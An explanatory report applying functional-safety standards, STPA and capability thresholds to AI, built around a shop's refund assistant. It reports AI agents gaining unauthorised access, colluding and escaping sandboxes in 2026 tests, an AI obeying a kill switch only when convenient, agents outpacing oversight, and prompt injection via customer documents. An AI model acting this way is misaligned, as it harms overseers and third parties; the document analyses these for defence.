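The last column is the reciprocal of the middle one. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, describes SIL 1 as allowing at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands and SIL 2 as allowing one in 100.

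Suppose that without protection, a machine would kill one person every 10 years, and people would tolerate one death in 800 years. The safety function must reduce the risk by a factor of 800/10 = 80. Its probability of failure on demand can be at most 1/80, or 0.0125, which is in the SIL 1 band. (The example is IEC's. A note beside it puts the factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band, but IEC's own table makes it SIL 1.)

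For functions that work continuously or face more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 1 then requires fewer than 0.00001 per hour, or about one every 11 years.

### Usage levels: how much the protection relies on AI

IEC 61508 dates from before modern machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, tries to connect the two. It offers an example of a scheme that grades AI by its role in a safety function and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The report is mainly about machines that can injure people or damage the environment, although functional safety can extend to serious economic loss. Applying its six usage levels to the shop's refunds therefore stretches them a little:

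| Usage level | The AI's role | Example for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A classifier blocks claims that look fraudulent |
| A2 | Works inside that system but cannot make decisions automatically | A model reads the refund limit's logs and warns staff if the limit seems broken |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding model writes the program that enforces the limit |
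| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | A coding model writes a screen that shows staff doubtful refunds |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Better training makes the assistant request fewer bad refunds, so the limit has less to block |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A model writes product descriptions on a server with no link to refunds |

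Level C fits the assistant, even though it is the source of the bad refunds, because the levels grade how much the *protection* relies on AI, and here the protection is the £50 limit. Level C is only for AI whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. If the shop removes the limit because a new model "never overpays", the model's training becomes the protection, and level C no longer fits.

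The levels also cover AI that never runs in the finished product. A coding model that writes the refund limit can introduce a systematic fault that remains even if the shop later deletes the model.

### Technology classes: how well engineers can assure it

The second grade has three classes:

- *Class I:* engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand.
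- *Class II:* existing standards cover only part of the job, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods for the rest.
- *Class III:* existing standards do not suffice, and nobody knows a set of methods that would fill the gap.

One product can contain components of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

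Combining the two grades gives the following results:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | An appropriate set of requirements, based on existing standards and additional methods | No adequate approach known when the report appeared |
| D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme also assumes that the model stops learning before it goes into operation. Only level D allows learning to continue.

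The class II column has the same entry at all five levels from A1 to C. An A1 classifier presumably needs stronger evidence than a level C aid, but the table doesn't list the requirements for either, so it is more useful for ruling out combinations than for planning the work.

A classifier that compares refund claims with order records could plausibly reach class II. A classifier that detects "serious help towards a weapon" seems closer to class III, because experts may not agree on what it should block.

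The assistant is a problem if its language model is class III, since the table has no adequate approach for class III at level C. The shop might argue for level D by designing the limit for the worst case, in which the assistant requests bad refunds all day. The limit would then have to run separately, where the assistant could neither change nor overload it. Separation is probably the scheme's most practical lesson for anyone using a large language model, because it is the only option that does not require them to show that the model is dependable.

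### The three-stage realisation principle

For AI that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 divides the technology into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge (including by training) from that data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. Engineers use these stages alongside the life cycle so that they also examine the data, which largely determines how a trained model behaves.

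At each stage, engineers work through four steps:

1. They choose the properties that the system should have.
2. They list the topics that bear on each property.
3. They select methods for dealing with each topic.
4. They derive acceptance criteria from those methods.

The criteria then support an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

One worked example in the report is a car whose neural network interprets camera images. The network contributes to braking decisions, so it is at usage level A1. The relevant properties are specifiability (how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image), interpretability, generalisation, domain shift (whether the car has left the conditions covered by the training data), robustness, diversity and confidence.

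At the training stage, specifiability covers, among other topics, how people label the images. Under a sample criterion, two independent annotators mark the lane boundaries pixel by pixel in each image, and a third annotates a random 10% of the images. The report places the network in class II because methods exist for addressing the chosen properties. It also assigns class II to a network that helps a warehouse robot decide when to stop.

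The shop could use the same steps for an A1 refund classifier. At the data stage, the shop might require examples of every common type of claim, including claims with photographs. At the training stage, two employees could label each claim separately. At the output stage, the shop could measure how many fraudulent claims the classifier misses and check whether new claims still resemble the old ones.

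These steps make the shop's choices easier to inspect, but they don't determine the numbers. For the robot, the report lists scores for single pixels, whole images and sequences of images but gives no minimum acceptable score, so the shop would still have to derive its acceptable miss rate from the loss it can tolerate.

TR 5469 covers only protective functions, which are the second step of the three-step method. The shop therefore could not use the table to grade a decision to give the assistant no refund tool, even though that decision may protect the shop better than an A1 classifier would.

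### The successor, TS 22440

ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 as a technical report, which contains no requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development as a technical specification. It covers the same three uses of AI: inside a safety function, under the protection of a conventional safety function, and as a tool for developing safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification will also include general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

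ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1 of TS 22440, *Requirements*, in May 2024. Part 3 contains examples of application, and the vote on its committee draft closed in April 2026. A committee draft is still some way from publication, so a supplier that advertises compliance with TS 22440 based on that draft is relying on text that may change.

The new specification matters because IEC 61508 is due to refer to it. BSI's notice *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of the draft third edition of Part 1. In that draft, IEC 61508 covers class I software directly and class II software in combination with the extra requirements in TS 22440. The notice gives no corresponding route for class III software, although hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. IEC's entry for the new edition (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the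 close of voting.

### A supervisor for the refund tool

TR 5469 favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure safely over one that relies only on improving the AI. It describes three such architectures, which engineers can use separately or together.

The first is a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits. The £50 cap does this for single refunds but doesn't limit their total. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes the general problem. In a system that changes over time, whether an output is safe depends on the system's current state. For refunds, the relevant state is the amount the shop has already committed.

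Let x be the total that the assistant has paid or queued today, r the refund it now requests, and B the most that the shop is willing to lose in a day. The supervisor allows the refund only if

r ≤ 50 and x + r ≤ B

The total starts at zero and can rise only when x + r is no greater than B, so it can never exceed B. With B = £2,000, even an assistant under an attacker's complete control can pay out no more than £2,000 a day. This guarantee holds whatever the model does, provided the supervisor counts queued payments as well as completed ones. Otherwise, an attacker could queue hundreds of refunds before the first one clears.

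Control engineers use *barrier functions* to derive limits of this kind for machines. The calculation must allow for inertia, because a robot arm cannot stop instantly and must start slowing before it reaches the edge of the safe area. Such limits tend to be conservative. In the shop, for example, genuine refunds might reach £2,000 by noon on a busy day after Christmas, and staff would have to approve the rest.

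### Switching to a backup

In the second architecture, a monitor checks for signs that the AI is failing and switches to a backup if it finds any. The monitor can examine the inputs, the outputs or the model's internal activity. For refunds, it might detect a type of document that was absent from the training data, or an unusual run of payments just under the limit. The backup could be an ordinary web form that issues a refund only after the returned item reaches the warehouse. It could also be inaction, with refunds suspended until someone investigates.

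Checking each input separately can miss a gap in the training data. For example, a claim's price, date and product may each be ordinary, but the combination may be absent from the training data. Switching away from the model when its confidence is low would not help if the model is overconfident. If the monitor is itself an AI, engineers also have to justify treating it as independent of the model it monitors.

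The backup needs as much scrutiny as the monitor. If the web form accepts forged returns that the assistant would have caught, an attacker will send strange documents to trigger the switch. A human backup can also make things worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards document gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously, unaware that there is black ice on the road.

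### Redundancy with diverse components

The third architecture uses several components for the same job and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. Copies of one model would share its systematic failures, so the components should differ. TR 5469 suggests using separate development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, and posing the problem in different ways.

The shop could have one model judge whether a claim looks fraudulent. A second could calculate the refund due from the order record alone, and a third component could be a fixed set of rules. Only the first would read the customer's documents, so an instruction hidden in them would reach only that model. Giving the components different inputs may help more than buying the models from different companies, which helped little in Yang's measurements of AI judges.

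The shop also has to choose how many of the three components must approve a refund. If two are enough, one faulty component cannot cause a bad refund or block a genuine one. Requiring all three would stop more bad refunds, but any one component could then block a genuine one. For a £20 refund, a majority vote is probably good enough.

TR 5469 acknowledges that diversity among redundant components does not always protect against attackers. Inputs designed to fool one network often fool others with a different architecture. Engineers who rely on redundancy should therefore show that no common cause can make the components fail together.

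### Why a 5% miss rate earns no SIL

Suppose a classifier that blocks dangerous answers misses 5% of dangerous requests in a developer's tests. Its probability of failure on demand appears to be 0.05, within the SIL 1 band of 0.01 to 0.1, and its risk reduction factor would be 1/0.05 = 20. This test result alone would not justify calling it a SIL 1 classifier.

But the 5% applies only to a particular set of test requests. Attackers choose their own and can look for ones that get through, whereas the pressure in a vessel isn't chosen to make the valve stick. Even someone who tried 20 requests like those in the test set at random would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64).

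The draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious actions during hazard and risk analysis. Beyond that, it mostly refers them to separate security standards, although they must still protect the system if they foresee an attack. A SIL therefore does not certify that a function can withstand an intelligent opponent.

The low-demand band also doesn't fit, because it covers functions that face at most one demand a year. Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests reach the classifier each year and it misses 50. The SIL 1 limit for frequent demands is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the classifier's failure rate is about 570 times the limit. To meet the limit, it could miss only about 1 dangerous request in 11,400.

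The standard also requires evidence about development, so a better test score would still not be enough. A second BSI notice, for Part 3 of the draft, covers software. It grades the required techniques for avoiding and controlling faults by *systematic capability*, a measure of how well people have guarded against systematic failures. The developer would need evidence about the specification, tools, verification and handling of later changes. A developer with only a trained network and a test score would lack most of it.

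Finally, a SIL belongs to a complete safety function. The classifier only flags an answer, and another program has to withhold it. If that program times out and releases the answer unchecked, the classifier's accuracy is irrelevant. The draft standard can apply to a component, but it does not give the component a final SIL.

The £50 limit is a much better candidate. An engineer can specify it in one sentence and test it at £50.00 and £50.01, and a customer's wording does not affect it. Even so, the shop may not need a SIL. IEC 61508 does not cover a system that can make the risk tolerable on its own with less than SIL 1 performance, so a shop that needs only a fivefold reduction in losses falls outside the standard.

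### Capability thresholds grade the model

Developers of the most advanced models instead use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter measures. They often revise the frameworks that set these thresholds, so it is safest to compare dated versions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also had to have safeguards in place during its development.

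In mid-2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. One threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical education significant help with a biological or similar weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined Critical Capability Levels for separate kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It recommended a security level for each, and called for a safety case before the external launch of a model that had reached a relevant capability level.

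All three resemble SILs in demanding more protection where the potential harm is greater, but they grade something else:

| Scheme | What it grades | What a stricter grade leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level | How dependable a safety function must be | A lower permitted failure rate and more rigorous development |
| Usage level | How directly a safety function relies on AI | Closer scrutiny of the AI |
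| Technology class | How well engineers can assure the AI | Additional methods, or a finding that no adequate ones exist |
| Capability threshold | How much severe harm a model could enable | Stronger security and safeguards |

Like part of a hazard analysis, a capability threshold identifies models that need strong protection, but these versions did not set a maximum failure rate for that protection. Two companies could agree that a model had crossed a threshold, and one could then use a classifier that missed 1% of dangerous requests while the other used one that missed 20%. Each would have to argue that its safeguards were sufficient.

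A developer could use the idea of a required risk reduction and state how much harm it would tolerate from a model above each threshold. It would then have to estimate how much harm would occur without safeguards, which is far harder for biological weapons than for a machine with an accident record. A precise target based on a guess might create false confidence, so for now giving a range with stated assumptions seems more honest than assigning a SIL.

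Capability thresholds also concern severe harms, so they don't cover the shop's refunds. A model far below every threshold can still repeatedly pay false £49 claims overnight if nobody has limited the refund tool.

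## Control structure: interventions as constraints, commands and feedback

A safety integrity level applies to one safety function at a time, but an accident can happen while every function works as specified. Suppose the shop's assistant approves a £45 refund and is instructed to try again if no confirmation arrives within a minute. On a busy day the confirmation takes 90 seconds, so the assistant approves the refund again. The refund tool pays every approval it receives, and the customer gets £90. The £50 limit worked, because each payment was below £50, and the retry rule and the refund tool also worked as designed.

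The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a more damaging case. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### Safety as a control problem

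Safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents covers such cases. In her view, safety is an *emergent property* of a whole system. It arises from how the parts interact, so checking each part separately cannot establish it. A system is safe while people, software and organisations keep it within *safety constraints*, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident means that this control was inadequate.

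The usual alternative is to describe an accident as a chain of failures and put barriers between the links. Leveson and Thomas include Reason's Swiss cheese model in this category, and bow-tie diagrams also belong there. They object that a chain of failures can't describe an accident in which nothing failed. It is also poorly suited to feedback, as in the shop, where slow confirmations cause repeat approvals, which add to the load and slow confirmations further. Engineers who calculate the probability of a chain have to treat each failure as random, which Leveson and Thomas think is wrong for software and people.

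This objection is easy to overstate. Someone drawing a bow-tie could list "the assistant retries too early" as a cause, although the method does little to help them think of it. Leveson and Thomas treat chains of failures as a special case of their own model, so barriers against a hidden instruction are as useful as before.

### Losses, hazards and controllers

Leveson's theory comes with a method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps. Analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses they could not accept. For refunds, there might be two:

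- L1: the shop loses money.
- L2: a customer goes without money that the shop owes.

The analysts then name the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's "potential source of harm" because it leaves out conditions in the environment that the designers can't control, such as a dishonest customer. The hazards here are that a payment the shop does not owe is under way (H1, leading to L1) and that a refund it owes is still unpaid after 14 days (H2, leading to L2).

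Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shop pays only the refunds it owes". Analysts can add another constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, such as "staff must find and cancel any incorrect refund before it clears".

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with the most authority at the top:

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
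| Shop manager | Refund policy, staffing, limits | Weekly totals, complaints |
| Supervisor | Permission for refunds above £50; "suspend refunds" | Alerts, the assistant's log |
| Assistant | "Approve refund" | Order records, payment confirmations |

The refund tool and the payments are at the bottom of the diagram. Every controller has rules for choosing commands and a *process model*, its picture of what it controls. Commands in the diagram may not be obeyed, and feedback may be inaccurate. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a fault, such as a supervisor who is allowed to suspend refunds but receives no information about them.

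### Four ways for "approve refund" to be unsafe

The third step takes each command and asks when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example for "approve refund" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A customer has returned a faulty heater, and the assistant does not approve the refund | H2 |
| Given | The assistant approves a refund that the shop has already paid | H1 |
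| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant approves a £60 refund before the supervisor has given permission, and the claim is false | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | During a recall, the assistant turns on automatic approval for one heater and leaves it on after the recall ends | H1 |

The last kind applies only to commands that have a duration, so a single approval can't be unsafe in that way. Leveson and Thomas hold that the list of four kinds is complete. An excessive amount, such as £450 instead of £45, falls under "given".

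Each entry includes the context in which the command is unsafe, because designers would leave out a command that was always unsafe. Analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail when it is needed.

A barrier scheme would probably miss the first row, where a customer is left waiting and no harmful event reaches a barrier. A safeguard can even cause the wait. If the faulty heater cost £60, the refund needs the supervisor's permission, and the supervisor may be on holiday.

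### Which part of the loop to repair

In the fourth step, analysts write *loss scenarios*. These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Several scenarios can lead to the same double refund, and each suggests a different intervention:

| Part of the loop | Why the shop pays twice | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules | The instructions say to retry without checking | Require a check of the payment record first |
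| Picture of the process | In a long conversation, the assistant no longer has its earlier approval in view | Show it a list of approved refunds |
| Command | The network delivers one approval twice | Make the tool pay once for each returned item |
| Feedback | The tool never confirms successful payments | Add a confirmation |
| Timing | The confirmation arrives after the retry | Wait longer before retrying |

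This scheme classifies interventions by the part of the control loop they repair. Its categories overlap a little, since a late confirmation is a fault in both feedback and timing. In this example, paying only once per item would stop the double payment in every row, so the shop should do that first. It should still fix the missing confirmation, because otherwise the assistant may tell a customer that a successful payment has failed.

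Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software didn't show this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The university that owned the simulator could have retrained the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but the best repair was to add the missing feedback.

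### Training, staffing, incentives and regulation

The manager controls the supervisor, who controls the assistant, so the same analysis applies one level up. Training can correct the supervisor's beliefs about which claims the assistant misjudges. A bonus for clearing the queue changes the supervisor's goals and will presumably lead to hasty approvals. Regulations are commands from above the manager, and incident reports are part of the feedback.

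Staffing mostly affects timing. Suppose 300 refunds a day need the supervisor's permission and each takes two minutes. The supervisor can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows by 60 a day. After five days, 300 customers are waiting, although no component has failed.

These measures fit poorly into barrier schemes. Under the process-industry rule, a safeguard counts only if it can stop the event by itself, and a training course can't stop a refund. Training does fit into a control structure, because it changes how well a controller works. Leveson and Thomas also count culture, the courts and insurance as controls. An insurer that insists on a refund limit, for example, influences how the shop works.

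*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses a fatal 2016 crash to show why the level above the operator matters. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and Tesla stressed that drivers must stay alert. US investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers but also found that the car's design let its driver disengage for long periods. Following Leveson, Dobbe treats operator error as a product of the operator's environment, so the fix should include a design that prevents long disengagement.

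### From welfare fraud to coding agents

Dobbe also lists four conditions for control: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. Decisions rested on illegitimate inputs, the system had no model of what an accusation does to a family, and no safeguards constrained it. The diagnosis is convincing, but it comes after the event, and it identifies so many failures that it gives little guidance on what to repair first.

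*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses STPA to anticipate hazards in a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case for AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them). The analysis identified causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius recommends using STPA to complement capability thresholds and model evaluations, and to check their coverage.

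In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) sort the causes of lost control by component of the control loop. One cause they list under the controller's rules is a lack of constraints from higher levels, which can happen when AI development outpaces regulation. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent because an AI system can work much faster than its human supervisors. Their analysis covers one simple loop during operation, with a human controller and the AI inside the controlled process, and leaves out groups of agents and self-improving systems.

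Identifying where control broke down does not always show where best to intervene. In one entry in Barrett and colleagues' table, an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended, and it obeys a kill switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. They class this as a fault in the controller's process model, because the human controller was wrong about the AI's goals. But correcting the human's mistake would not change those goals.

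### When the agent is faster than its overseers

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed application in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against bow-tie analysis because it looks for failed components and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

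They identified eight hazards, and two of them apply to almost any agent:

- *Excess permissions.* The agent has more access than its task requires. The company must restrict access to the minimum, revoke any excess before the agent uses it, and undo the changes if it is too late for that.
- *Operation faster than oversight.* The agent acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. The company must make oversight faster for safety-relevant actions, or else slow the agent down or hold back its outputs.

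The second hazard can make a correct command useless. In one example from Carlucci and colleagues, the safety team orders a shutdown after the agent has produced harmful outputs. The team may have waited for an internal decision procedure, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that gives a 30-minute delay for reviewing the company's internal coding agents. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

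With related methods, they also examined who holds authority and how controls weaken over time. In the published safety frameworks and laws they combined, a named officer could expand internal deployment before an audit was complete, but they found no named person who could narrow it. Such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. They also describe a plausible drift in which exceptions to permissions accumulate and staff remove alerts that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken several controls.

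These hazards are hypotheses about a generic developer, which the researchers reconstructed from public sources without observing any company at work. They say only operational data could confirm whether the hazards occur.

### Thirty practitioners' first impressions

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked whether people in the industry would want to use such methods. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing STPA, using a new surgical technique as the example, and ten minutes discussing the method. Participants also discussed Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component or step can fail.

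Participants thought both methods would give their work a sound structure. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, while FMEA seemed to them to ignore how people interact with the system. But STPA was less familiar and would need more coordination between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Product teams had incentives to launch, and participants wanted evidence of what STPA delivers before adopting it.

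They also had trouble deciding where the control structure of a machine learning system should end, and questioned how the methods would work for a language model with many uses or no specific one. The interviews left too little time for proper feedback on loss scenarios.

None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and most worked for large multinationals. The study is reasonable evidence about the obstacles to adopting STPA, but almost no evidence about whether the method finds hazards in AI systems, because nobody carried out an analysis.

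### Effort, boundaries and missing probabilities

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus others, while using far fewer resources. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the labour STPA requires, rather than its value, is the main constraint on its use. The work multiplies quickly. Three controllers with four commands each lead to 48 questions about unsafe commands (3 × 4 × 4), and checking five parts of the loop for each would lead to 240 more. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for that last step, partly to help newcomers, who get stuck there, and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

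Language models can do some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest loss scenarios and another to group them, and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards such as emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors.

The results also depend on where analysts draw the boundary. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Analysts who examine only the model may find it fair, but if they included police practice, they would see that officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and that those arrests become new training data. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers can partly control. Analysts still have to use judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same sources.

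Finally, STPA does not estimate likelihood. FMEA ranks failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, though the scores are often guesses. STPA can rank results only by the importance of the losses they lead to. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no priorities, because public data could not support them. The shop, however, has logs that show how often the assistant retries a payment, so it could use STPA to find the scenarios and its own counts to decide which to deal with first.

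### A controller that nobody specified

To use STPA, analysts must be able to describe a controller's rules and its model of the process. They can read these in the specification of an aircraft's brake controller, but a trained model has no such specification. Rismani and colleagues' participants made the similar point that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside the network.

Commands and feedback are also harder to separate when the system is a language model. The diagram has separate arrows for them, but the assistant receives both as text. An instruction hidden in a customer's document, which arrives as feedback, can therefore work as a command. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to consider feedback that an attacker has falsified, so a careful analysis should identify this risk if the analysts treat every document as a possible source of commands.

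Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that if people could not control such a system at all, trying to draw its control structure might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

For the shop's assistant, the difficulty mostly affects the fourth step. Analysts can list the commands its tools accept, and when each would be unsafe, without knowing why the model might give them. Where they can't explain the model's behaviour, they can assume it may give any of those commands at any time, and concentrate on repairing the refund tool and the supervisor's part of the loop.

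## One set of interventions under every scheme

The table below places the ten interventions for the shop's assistant under seven schemes. It leaves out functional safety grades, which apply only to protective functions. Each row refers to the hazard that the intervention mainly addresses. On the bow-tie, the central event is that a user receives dangerous help or that the assistant takes an unauthorized action. An asterisk marks a placement that a careful reader could dispute.

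| Intervention | Takes effect | Part changed | Strategy | Rank | Handling of faults | Side of the bow-tie | Place in the control loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | When a user asks | Data | Safe design | Design* | Prevention | Before | Assistant's knowledge* |
| Checking fine-tuning data | At each later claim | Data* | Safe design* | Design* | Prevention* | Before | Assistant's rules |
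| Refusal training | When a user asks | Model | Safe fail* | Guard* | Prevention* | Before | Assistant's rules |
| Adversarial testing | When someone acts on the results | None | Procedure | None | Removal* | None* | Feedback to the developer |
| Narrow tool permissions | At each refund | System | Reserve* | Guard* | Tolerance | Before | Commands |
| Output classifier | At each answer | System | Safe fail* | Guard | Tolerance | Before* | Commands |
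| Live monitoring with review | When someone responds | System | Procedure | None | Tolerance* | After* | Feedback |
| Staged release | From launch | Access* | Procedure* | None* | Forecasting* | After* | Timing* |
| Shutdown and rollback plan | When staff carry it out | System* | Safe fail* | Guard* | Tolerance | After | Commands |
| Instructions to users | When users follow them | Ecosystem | Procedure | Information | Prevention* | Before* | Users' rules |

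Of the 70 entries, 28 are open to dispute. Classifying interventions by when they take effect causes no disagreement, but it separates them poorly because nearly all take effect only once people are using the assistant.

Staged release has six disputed entries, more than any other row. Most schemes sort ways of changing or protecting a product, whereas staged release changes how many people the product can hurt, so each column classifies it by one of its side effects. It counts as forecasting because the shop learns from the first few hundred customers how often the assistant fails, and as timing because their complaints can arrive before the wider launch. A plain description, such as "300 customers for four weeks", is more useful than any of the six labels.

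People would resolve all four disputes about how to classify checks on fine-tuning data if they agreed on whether the checks are work on the dataset or on the resulting model.

Adversarial testing has "None" in three columns because it changes no part of the assistant and blocks no path to harm. It still belongs in the shop's plans, because without it the shop would know much less about whether the other nine interventions work.

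The refund limit and the output classifier have the same entries in five of the seven columns, ignoring asterisks. Both are guards in the system that tolerate a fault by blocking a command before the harmful event. They differ in what they depend on, which none of the columns records. A clever user can get past the classifier by disguising a request, but no wording will get a £60 refund past a £50 limit.

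### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, these included the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not examine OpenAI's remedies, so most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

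Both companies described their measures in August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI added more in the following months. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment, and *alignment training* teaches a model to act as its developers intend.

| Measure | Company | What it does about the hazard | It works only if |
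|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training or tests | Both | Removes it during the pause | Something changes before the restart |
| Training without live internet access | OpenAI | Removes the route to outside systems | The isolation holds |
| Stronger sandboxes | Both | Guards against escape | Agents find no flaw in them |
| Checking that test tasks are solvable | Anthropic | Removes one reason to look for a way out | Reviewers find the broken tasks |
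| More alignment training | OpenAI | Makes harmful actions less likely | The training carries over to new situations |
| Monitoring with alerts | Both | Detects harmful actions | Someone responds in time |
| A classifier that blocks actions | Anthropic | Detects and stops attempts to escape | It recognises the attempt |
| Restricting access to model weights | Both | Limits what an agent or intruder can reach | Staff do not restore the access |
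| Moving staff to security | Both | Nothing directly | The staff build or repair something |
| Safety cases for training runs | OpenAI | Nothing directly | Someone can refuse to continue |

Some of these measures predate the July incidents. In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and as part of the same effort, it reduced the number of accounts with access to its models' weights.

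The requirement for safety cases also needs careful wording. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scorer rewards success. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal because it doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

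### Measures that remove a hazard, and measures that detect it

A pause ranks highest in the order of preference, as a form of elimination, because an agent that isn't running can't break into anything. But it eliminates the risk only while it lasts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills.

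OpenAI used its pause to strengthen sandboxes and extend monitoring. In September, one of its research models still reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for another 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training on 1 October after barring internet access.

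Training offline comes closest in the set to a lasting design measure. An agent with no connection can't reach an outside system, whatever it tries to do, but this protection depends on guards that keep the connection closed. Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new arrangements. The agents found ways out of sandboxes and onto the live internet, and OpenAI says it then closed those routes. Finding the weaknesses in a test was much better than finding them in another incident, but the result makes it hard to call the hazard eliminated.

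A less conspicuous measure may remove more of the problem. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the July incident, and some of those tasks may have been impossible. The 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

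(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

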